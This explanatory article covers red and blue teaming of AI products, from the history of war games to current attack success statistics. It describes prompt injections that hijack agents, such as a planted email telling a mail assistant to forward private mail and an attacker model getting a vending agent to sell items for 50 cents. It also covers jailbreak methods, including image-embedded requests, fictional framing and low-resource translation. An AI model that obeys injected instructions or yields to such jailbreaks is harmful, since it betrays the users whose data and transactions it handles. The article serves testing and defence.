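# Red teams and blue teams in AI development, and how their findings shape products

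## What do red team and blue team mean for an AI product?

In AI development, a red team is a group of people, often aided by software, who try to make a product fail so that its developer can fix the failure. A blue team builds, runs and repairs the product's defences. Both terms began in military war games and came to AI through computer security.

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a feature that reads a customer's incoming email, summarises it and drafts replies. The red team first plays a dishonest customer and asks the assistant to write a fraudulent message to a bank's clients. When it refuses, they try one pretext after another until something works. Then they play an outsider and send the test account an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger, and check whether it obeys.

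The blue team uses both results to fix the feature. It may train the model to recognise the disguised request, filter what the assistant writes, and require the customer to click a button before the assistant sends anything. It will also want to log attempts, so that staff notice when a real attacker tries the same thing. It then has to check whether these changes cause over-refusals, meaning that the product blocks legitimate requests. For example, the new filter might also stop a bank employee from writing a warning about fraud.

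The *model* in this example is the trained network that produces the text. The *product* is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools, interface and accounts. The assistant can leak mail only because the product gives it a mailbox and a way to send, so a test of the model alone would miss the leak. The disguised request is a *jailbreak*, an input by which a user gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The email carries a *prompt injection*, which consists of instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads and wrongly obeys. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a harmful result less likely or less damaging, such as the confirmation button. When the company releases the feature, it may describe its tests and safeguards in a public document called a *system card*.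 Usage of these terms still varies, and NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on AI in the hope of establishing a common language.

### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The English terms are better documented from the 1960s. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites two histories that date the US military's formal use of "red team" to that decade, when red stood for the Soviet Union.

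*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US Air Force. In one, about a hypothetical crisis in northern Europe in 1966, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, a RED team played the Soviet Union, and a CONTROL team played everyone else. BLUE and RED withdrew for about an hour to plan, then returned and revealed their plans, and CONTROL ruled on what would have happened. Averch and Lavin thought such games were poor at predicting real crises but useful for finding questions that deserved study. AI red teams seem to be good at finding such questions too.

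Senior officials had also adopted the vocabulary. In *War Games*, a letter from the CIA to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Helms (1964) accepted an invitation to a game called SIGMA I-64 and said the agency's director expected to join the "Blue Senior Policy Team". An article in War on the Rocks quotes the red team from a 1962 game in the same series, which dealt with Vietnam: "our objective was to win even though it might take years". The red players thought blue was merely trying not to lose. The red team was useful because it understood the contest differently from blue.

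Computer security adopted the practice in stages. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) collects declassified papers from a June 1997 exercise in which an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The team attacked American infrastructure and military networks with off-the-shelf equipment, and a blue team drawn from several agencies had to recommend responses. "We had the Blue Team on the run by the third day," recalled Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets. He said his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. Largely because of the exercise, the Defense Department set up its first joint command for defending computer networks in December 1998, which grew into today's US Cyber Command.

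The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, argued in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) that red and blue teams should interact closely, and that the red team's job is to improve the blue team's skills or plan, not to win. The report lists several ways a red team can fail, such as losing its independence and guessing what its sponsor wants to hear, or being so far removed from decisions that nobody needs to listen to it.

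Official definitions keep this cooperative purpose. NIST's *red team* entry, from a 2022 national-security glossary, describes a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack and also tasked with "demonstrating what works for the defenders". NIST's *blue team* entry has two meanings. In the first, a blue team defends an organisation's systems against real or mock attack over a significant period, under rules that a neutral "white team" referees. In the second, it reviews a customer's network and recommends repairs, often before any red team arrives. AI companies need both kinds of work because they must design safeguards before launch and monitor them afterwards.

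A *purple team* is a red team and a blue team working together. The red members repeat an attack while the blue members adjust their detection until they catch it, so the defenders don't have to wait weeks for a written report. In a small company, the same few people may do both jobs.

### What generative AI changes

A traditional intruder looks for a way into a system. Generative AI adds failures of another sort, and the older methods fit them imperfectly.

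One difficulty is that a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request later. If an attack has an independent 2% chance of working on each try, a tester who tries it ten times has only about an 18% chance of seeing it work, but if users make 100,000 attempts, about 2,000 will succeed. Testers therefore often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited result. Majumdar and colleagues want AI developers to borrow heavily from cybersecurity, but concede that this randomness may limit how much they can borrow.

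A chatbot can also cause harm through what it writes, such as abuse or dangerous advice, even when its security is intact. In the 1997 exercise, harm meant outsiders gaining control of a network. Whether an intruder opened an account is a matter of fact, but people have to judge whether a paragraph is harmful, and their judgments differ. Majumdar and colleagues argue for including different communities in the testing because engineers alone may not recognise what others experience as harm.

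The attacker doesn't need much skill either. Jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, as *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explained after a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up there to test eight language models. Some tasks were as simple as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, or to reveal a fake credit card number. People who mean no harm also trigger failures by using a product in ways its designers didn't expect.

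Finally, a flaw in a model is often hard to fix the way engineers fix ordinary software. If a program fails to check a password, an engineer can find the place in the code and add the check. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training, so a flaw usually has no single location. The developer can train the model further on examples of the attack, but this may block only the wordings in those examples, or it may make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar. Some flaws in an AI product are still in ordinary software, such as the mail assistant's ability to send without a click, which the blue team can simply remove.

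### Benchmarks, audits and moderation

People often use "red teaming" for any test of an AI system, which hides useful distinctions. A benchmark scores every model on the same fixed set of questions so that anyone can compare the results. A red team probes whatever looks weak and changes its approach when something fails. A successful attack can then become a fixed test for the next version. According to Majumdar and colleagues, much of what developers now call red teaming is structured testing that developers could automate.

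An audit checks a product or company against a stated standard and ends in a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because staff who believe they are being audited may share less about their system's weak points. Similarly, a memo that the Defense Science Board drafted for the Secretary of Defense stated that red teams "are not an oversight function".

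Content moderation applies the company's rules, case by case, to what real users write or generate. A red team makes up its own cases, ideally before any user encounters a problem. Moderation belongs with the blue team's work, and what moderators see can suggest where the red team should look next.

### How much should a red team question?

People in the field disagree about how much of an AI product red teaming should cover. In the narrow sense, it means attacking a finished model with prompts. CSET observed that the DEF CON contest and the publicity around expert testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 had encouraged this reading, which it considered inadequate. Writing clever prompts is closer to stress testing than to imitating a real adversary, and it leaves out AI systems that do not take language as input. It also tends to favour safety, the reduction of harm from misuse or malfunction, over security,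 the defence of the system against hostile actors. A thief who copies the model escapes any controls the developer put around it, and prompting would not reveal that the model could be stolen. Some companies already took a broader approach. Google's published account covered attempts to steal a model and to plant hidden triggers in one, and NVIDIA's included tabletop rehearsals of failure.

Majumdar and colleagues go much further. They separate "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system, and they spread the second over seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the mail feature needs AI at all and what the company must never allow it to do. At the design stage, it would ask how customers might come to rely on the summaries too much. At the data stage,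 it would ask whose emails the training set under-represents and whether an attacker could have planted samples in it. During development, it would ask whether an attacker might have altered the outside code that the feature depends on.

The red team would also examine the later stages. Before deployment, it would check whether the company can replace a released version with an earlier one (a rollback) without taking the whole service down. During maintenance, it would look for slow changes in behaviour and for alarms so frequent that staff have stopped reading them. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored mail and who will remember how the old system failed. Lawyers, managers and subject specialists would take part alongside engineers.

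The wide meaning has much in its favor. Many of the decisions that make the mail assistant dangerous, such as giving it access to private messages, are made before there is anything to prompt. There is also good precedent, because the Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams in 2003. But the board also warned that heavy-handed red teaming at an early stage can condemn promising ideas before they have had a chance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* presents an argument and a framework, but no experiment showing that seven-stage red teaming catches more failures than ordinary design review and security engineering would. If the term covers all of that work, a customer learns very little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a product.

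NIST's official definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* does not settle what the term covers. It describes a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and alongside the developers. The word "system" can include tools, accounts and filters, so the definition is wider than prompting a bare model. But "testing" suggests that something already exists to test, which fits poorly with questioning a project at its inception.

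President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same wording and added examples, such as discriminatory outputs and risks from misuse. Feffer and colleagues still found the definition "strikingly vague", and they base their complaint that broad appeals to red teaming verge on "security theater" on that vagueness. The order's definition did not specify which risks a red team should look for, who besides the developer should take part, or how anyone should report and manage the findings. A company that prompted a model for two days and one that attacked a finished product for six months could both claim to have met the definition.

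## How is an AI product red-teamed, and by whom?

There is no official definition of what a red team must do, but several companies have described broadly similar processes. The team chooses a system and a harm to test for, describes who might cause that harm, and sets the rules for the test. It then attacks the system, scores the responses, and checks that the results can be reproduced. Finally, it reports what it found and attacks again after the problem has been fixed.

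*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest accounts. It draws on more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products by October 2024. Some of these products were models that customers reach through the cloud, and others were whole systems, such as assistants, plug-ins and apps with a model inside. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and in 2021 the team still worked mainly on ordinary application security. Since then, it has increasingly tested for harmful content as well. Its targets have also changed, because Microsoft began connecting models to tools, databases and outside sources in 2023.

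### Choosing a harm and an attacker

Microsoft's red team starts with the harms it wants to prevent and works backwards to the ways someone could cause them. It decides which harms to focus on by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that cannot read encoded text is not worth attacking with encoded instructions. A model that summarises patient records needs more attention than the same model in a creative-writing tool.

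The team then writes down a threat model, a description of who might attack, how, and with what result. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide it into five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. Their example closely resembles the mail assistant described earlier. The actor is a scammer, and the method is prompt injection. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on where the scammer's link leads, and might be stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer. Separating weakness from impact helps the blue team because it can address either one, by training the model to ignore such instructions or by stopping the assistant from displaying links from strangers.

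Red teams play ordinary users as well as attackers. In one operation Microsoft's testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. In another they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying gender. They sent each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it on purpose, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

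Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, starts from written policy instead. The developer lists what the product must never produce and treats every item as a possible failure, then adds the product's common and rare uses. Google tells testers to include openly hostile requests as well as innocent-looking ones that touch on sensitive subjects such as health or religion. This method should cover the harms a company has already thought of, but Microsoft's probably leaves more room to find harms that no rule mentions yet.

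### Setting the rules

The team has to decide which version to attack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the options. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what it can do, but later training may make the results obsolete. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the refusals and filters, although it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the public product. Only the released product has all of these protections, but customers are already using it.

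Instructions and tools also influence what testers find. OpenAI lets testers explore freely when it is looking for unknown risks, and assigns topics and report forms when it wants results it can compare. Testers who use a programming interface can send requests automatically, while those who use the ordinary chat window see what a customer would see.

Other rules protect the public and testers. A working jailbreak is dangerous information, so the company has to control who learns of it. Testers may spend days reading disturbing material, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental-health support.

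### Probing the product

Google suggests that testers write a few dozen requests by hand for each type of failure and then use software to produce variations in length, vocabulary and topic. This tests the product broadly, and a person can then test further wherever its responses show signs of weakness.

The attacks are often simple. Some methods use a model's internal calculations to search for an input that defeats it, but they need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Microsoft's team found that basic tricks often worked as well as these methods or better. One model that accepted pictures and text usually refused illegal requests in writing but often complied when similar requests were placed in an image.

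Sometimes the weakness has little to do with AI. Microsoft's team played a hostile user uploading a file to an application that used generative AI to process videos. The testers found that the application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video, that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. In this attack, a specially made video could cause the company's own server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Because the server could reach internal resources that an outsider could not, the attacker might gain access and privileges that no customer should have.

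The product's engineers installed a secure version of FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw. They also moved the program into an isolated environment without network access, so that a similar flaw in future would give an attacker much less. Prompting the model would never have exposed this problem, and retraining it would not have helped. Bullwinkel and colleagues end their account with these repairs. The natural next step would be to upload the same kind of file again, and then some ordinary videos to check that the service still handled them.

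### Scoring what comes back

The video flaw was easy to judge, but reviewers often disagree about text. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic asked three reviewers to rate attacks that other people had carried out, then compared their ratings with the attackers' own. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.32 for five-point ratings and 0.49 when these were reduced to success or failure. Google's guide recommends having automatic classifiers label the outputs first and people check the uncertain cases, but people's backgrounds also affect their labels.

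The usual remedy is to write the scoring rules before the test. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains the rules at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. The team first lists what it will test: eight kinds of help an attacker might want, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Graders then score the request and the answer separately.

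They score the request before they read the answer, because a harmless answer makes a request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score the answer by asking what the user would still need to do harm. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the program and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target.

The two scores together determine the finding's severity, from P0 (critical) through P1 (high) to P2 (medium). If a model writes a working scanner (a program that looks for openings in a system), the finding is medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, and score what the user asked for.

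Over-refusal counts as a failure under these rules. Most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, developers or students, and a test that counted only dangerous answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused them all. Scale's testers therefore write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model that anyone can download, gave a prohibited answer to 44% of them. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. The test was simpler than the full method, with each prompt sent as a single message and another language model judging whether the answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The percentages don't measure over-refusal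 or attacks that unfold over a conversation. Scale profits when developers worry about such results, but the gap between 44% and 1% seems too wide to be explained by judging errors.

Oathout and colleagues use these numbers to argue that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain how a scanner works, because an attacker can ask a more permissive model. The argument is persuasive for common knowledge but weaker for tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, since a more permissive model couldn't help the attacker with those.

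### Reproducing, reporting and retesting

A harmful answer that appears once may be a fluke. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a single success, the team doesn't know why the prompt worked or how likely it is to work again. Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming contests, required entrants in one 2025 contest to submit attacks that succeeded in every test case. Of 64,844 submissions, 4,389 passed.

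OpenAI asks its testers to record the exact conversation, the type of problem, how serious they think it is, and their reasons. Staff then check whether the company has a rule about the problem. If no rule exists, they must write one or decide how the model should behave. When outside testers talked to GPT-4o, a model that answers aloud, it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Someone could use this fault for fraud, and it was also not what the product was supposed to do. OpenAI built safeguards against it and a test that detects any departure from the approved voices.

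Google recommends reporting overall rates and examples of bad failures, so that managers can use the report to decide whether to launch. At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. This division leaves the red team free to be blunt, but fixes depend on the product teams' time and budget.

A finding is easier to retest if the company turns it into an automated test, which it can repeat with little effort whenever the product changes. During work on the image generator DALL-E 3, testers found gaps that let through misleading, sexual or self-harm images. OpenAI took some of their prompts, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used an automated check to see whether the product now refused or safely rewrote each request.

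Testing with old attacks is not enough, because a repair may create a new weakness. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect continuous purple teaming, which keeps repeating such rounds, to make a product harder to attack than a single round would. They do not expect the work to end, but they aim to make a successful attack take more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

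### Staff and outside specialists

A company's own staff can start testing early, before the company is willing to show the product to outsiders. They can also inspect the software around the model, which is how Microsoft's team found the old copy of FFmpeg. Experience with a particular model helps too. In 2022, while paid outsiders were attacking Anthropic's models, the company's employees informally found that asking one model to play a malevolent character made it produce offensive text, a type of attack missing from the outsiders' data.

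However, staff share blind spots. Microsoft's testers tried the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. They could not say whether this would hold for languages with much less written material, or what people in other political and cultural settings would consider harmful. They also needed specialists to judge some answers.

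Outside specialists can judge abilities that general testers cannot. OpenAI, for example, had scientists examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Using outsiders also makes a company's claims easier to believe, but only up to a point, since the company usually selects the testers and decides what they can see. Another problem is that specialists who test an unreleased model get a head start over rivals in their own research or business.

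In July 2026 Microsoft announced a larger arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise the work now needs. The company gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting specialists to join its red-team operations. The gifts have no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means they need not test any Microsoft product. A group at New York University received $25,000, according to NYU (2026), which can help a research group but would not pay for many months of a specialist's time. The specialists who join Microsoft's operations will probably affect products sooner than the university laboratories will.

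### Bounty hunters

Bounty hunters earn money for what they find. CybersecAsia reported that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, worked with the security firm HackerOne to test two AI tools. Snap had listed eight categories of harmful imagery, including violence and eating disorders. It described specific images that its product should never create and offered a bounty for each. Twenty-one researchers from around the world tried to produce them.

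Snap adjusted the bounties during the exercise to keep the researchers interested. When several people produced the same prohibited image, it paid the bounty for the most realistic one and gave bonuses for other useful material. It accepted only adults, asked applicants how well they tolerated disturbing content, and blurred harmful images until the researcher chose to view them.

Many of the researchers knew little about AI. They got past the filters by describing a scene without using the words the filters recognised. Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, said their creativity and persistence surprised her. Bounties seem well suited to testing whether a determined person can cause a harm the company has already named, but they give researchers little reason to look for harms that carry no reward.

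### From crowdworkers to DEF CON

Companies can also recruit large numbers of people with no special training. For the Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers made 38,961 attacks, trying to make an assistant behave badly in open-ended conversations. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled their chances of catching a failure and gave Anthropic data for training.

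The crowd was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with different words filled in. Nobody tried to make the assistant write malicious software, even though its training data included computer code. When workers asked for dangerous chemical or weapons instructions, the researchers could not tell whether anyone involved knew enough to judge the answers. Still, the crowd found some things the researchers had not expected, including subtle ways to get misinformation from the assistant.

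Members of the general public red-teamed AI models at a DEF CON contest in August 2023, organised by the AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers whose models were tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers' slides of early results, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, count 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants could choose among 21 challenges, and they submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, of which the judges accepted 2,702.

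Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argued that such events bring in more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team has, ITPro Today reported. The most useful result supports her argument. The tricks that worked best were hard to tell apart from normal use, according to the organisers' later summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). People chatting with a model naturally mention their opinions and circumstances, as a manipulator would, and the model may then tell them what they want to hear. A red team that looks only for what criminals might do could easily miss this.

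Participants also favored the challenges they found more fun. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights and 191 about models that overcorrected for bias and so treated a majority and a minority group differently. The number of successes at such an event therefore reflects which challenges people enjoy as well as the models' weaknesses. The models were also hard to compare because some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection.

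The organisers of DEF CON's red-teaming challenge changed its format in 2024. Participants looked for major flaws in a language model instead of one-off jailbreaks, as CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the greater attention to process and rigour.

### Gray Swan's contests in late 2026

Public red teaming has since become a regular business. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes for its first contest, which opened in September 2024 and drew 631 people. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. In the contest from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models' rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts, and the rate varied widely between models. Only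 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

The early contests mostly involved getting chatbots to say prohibited things. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants jailbroke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. Developers have since made their models much harder to break, and the contests have moved to agents, which browse the web and act for their users.

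For its relaunch in October 2026, Gray Swan offered $300,000 for prompt injections that would hijack agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. The agents work in simulated environments, and Gray Swan and outside testers first check whether an agent could escape from them. A person has to direct every agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. It vets the participants in these contests, and they sign confidentiality agreements.

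These contests give developers fresh attacks from people who change tactics when something fails. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Participants hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer that tested its model only with attacks that had worked on weaker ones could therefore easily think it was safe. Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem, since developers can prepare for attacks they already know.

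The public may be playing a smaller part in red-teaming as the work becomes more technical. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has worked hard to keep its online community at about 15,000 members, and it now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. If the remaining contestants are mostly security specialists, the contests may uncover more ways to hijack an agent but fewer of the accidental failures that turned up at DEF CON.

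Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are Gray Swan's customers, and some of the companies whose models it tests pay for the contest prizes. Gray Swan does hide the models' names from contestants, which at least stops them from favouring or targeting a particular developer.

### Models that attack other models

Red-teaming by people is slow and expensive, so developers have tried to automate it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, describes the basic method. One model writes questions, the target answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. The researchers generated half a million questions for a chatbot, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

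They then rewarded the attacking model for each success. The most aggressive version got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Milder versions succeeded less often but asked more varied questions. The models also relied less on offensive questions than people did. In a set written by paid human attackers, 36% of the questions were offensive, against at most 19% for the models. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automatic testing tend to find different failures. The automatic method also misses any harm that the classifier doesn't recognise.

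Automated attackers still lacked variety in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger attacker, which the company trained against a range of defending models at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods.

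OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on prompt injections against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals cannot use it.

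For prompt injection, the best automated attacker has overtaken the people OpenAI compared it with. The task suits automation because a program can check whether the agent sent the file or changed the price. Whether a reply to a grieving person was cruel is harder to check automatically. Microsoft's team built a tool, PyRIT, to run attacks and score answers in bulk, and found that models could recognise explicit sexual content or hate speech reasonably well. The automated scores were less reliable for medicine and other specialised subjects. The team's testers still had to read some of the conversations themselves and ask whether the answers made them uncomfortable.

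## How far can a red-team result be trusted?

Red teams often summarize their results as an attack success rate. In November 2026, for example, Gray Swan published results on how well models resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Each figure is the chance that the safeguards fail on a single attempt, but a determined attacker will try more than once.

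### Fifty attempts instead of one

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over 50 attempts, that is about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 200 attempts, it is 94% and almost 100%, so the two models look much the same. The difference is easier to see in the number of attempts an attacker would need for an even chance of success, which is about 50 against Astra and about 12 against Neon.

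However, the formula is too pessimistic because real attempts are not independent, and some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose Astra's 1.4% came from a test in which 2% of the requests worked 70% of the time and the rest never worked. Fifty tries at every request would succeed on only 2% of them, not the formula's 51%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a forecasting method for this problem. They try each harmful request a limited number of times, estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, and use that to calculate how many requests will have succeeded at least once after N tries. When N is large, the share that still hasn't succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero.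 If α is 0.5, for instance, halving that share takes four times as many tries. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

The same spread can change which attack looks most dangerous. When Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, one was less successful on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one attempt per request would have ranked them in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

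The formula is too optimistic because attackers also learn. Someone who gets half an answer will keep the wording that worked and change the rest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with several leading developers, Davies distinguishes a single bad answer from a "universal" jailbreak, a method that works consistently across the many exchanges a harmful project needs. Davies reported that such testing had succeeded against every frontier model, although developers had made success much harder. An average of 1.4% per attempt understates the risk from someone who already has a universal jailbreak.

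In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of messages succeeded, but the successes were spread unevenly among participants. If each message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet nearly three-quarters never succeeded. A few very active people probably raised that average considerably, but skill and reusable methods must also have mattered a great deal.

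The 51% and 95% figures are therefore best read as illustrations of how fast a small risk can grow, not as forecasts for either product. A developer may also close an attacker's account long before the fiftieth attempt.

### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

Many studies calculate attack success rate by counting goals rather than attempts, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants answered, and it counts as a success if any attempt at it works. A researcher can therefore raise the rate simply by allowing more attempts.

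Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% against a version of Meta's Llama 2 and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and the second had only one. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They then sent 160 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each without any jailbreak, at a setting that made its answers unusually random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though that study judged success somewhat differently.

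Gray Swan's own numbers need the same care. Its contests count each message from a participant as an attempt, while its chemical test includes attacks that take several turns. In the November contest, success rates per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Terra's 0.3% and Astra's 1.4% don't show that Terra is safer than Astra.

Somebody, or some program, also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much this matters. One of their attacks translated 50 harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data. They tried it on three small open-weight models, which gave them 150 cases to judge in three ways:

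| Method of judging | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for stock phrases of refusal, and count a success if there are none | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model asked whether the answer is specific and convincing | 4 | 2.7% |

The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Choosing whichever judge gives the lowest score would not solve the problem. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the classifier counted no successes, while the language model counted 56 out of 150.

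In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of the three judges found a success. When they sent each one 100 times, the phrase search found at least one success for every request, and the language model found at least one for half of them. An informal check by hand found at least one success for about 42%. Today's leading models are much harder to break than Llama 2, which is old, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

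A judge's mistakes change the measured failure rate by an amount that can be calculated. The measured rate equals the true rate multiplied by the fraction of harmful answers the judge catches, plus the share of answers that are harmless multiplied by the fraction of those it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that both give harmful answers half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each could still produce failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

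False alarms matter most when the model rarely fails. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1.4% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of those answers but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 2.2%, and almost half of the flagged answers will be harmless. Because so few answers are flagged, a developer can have people read all of them.

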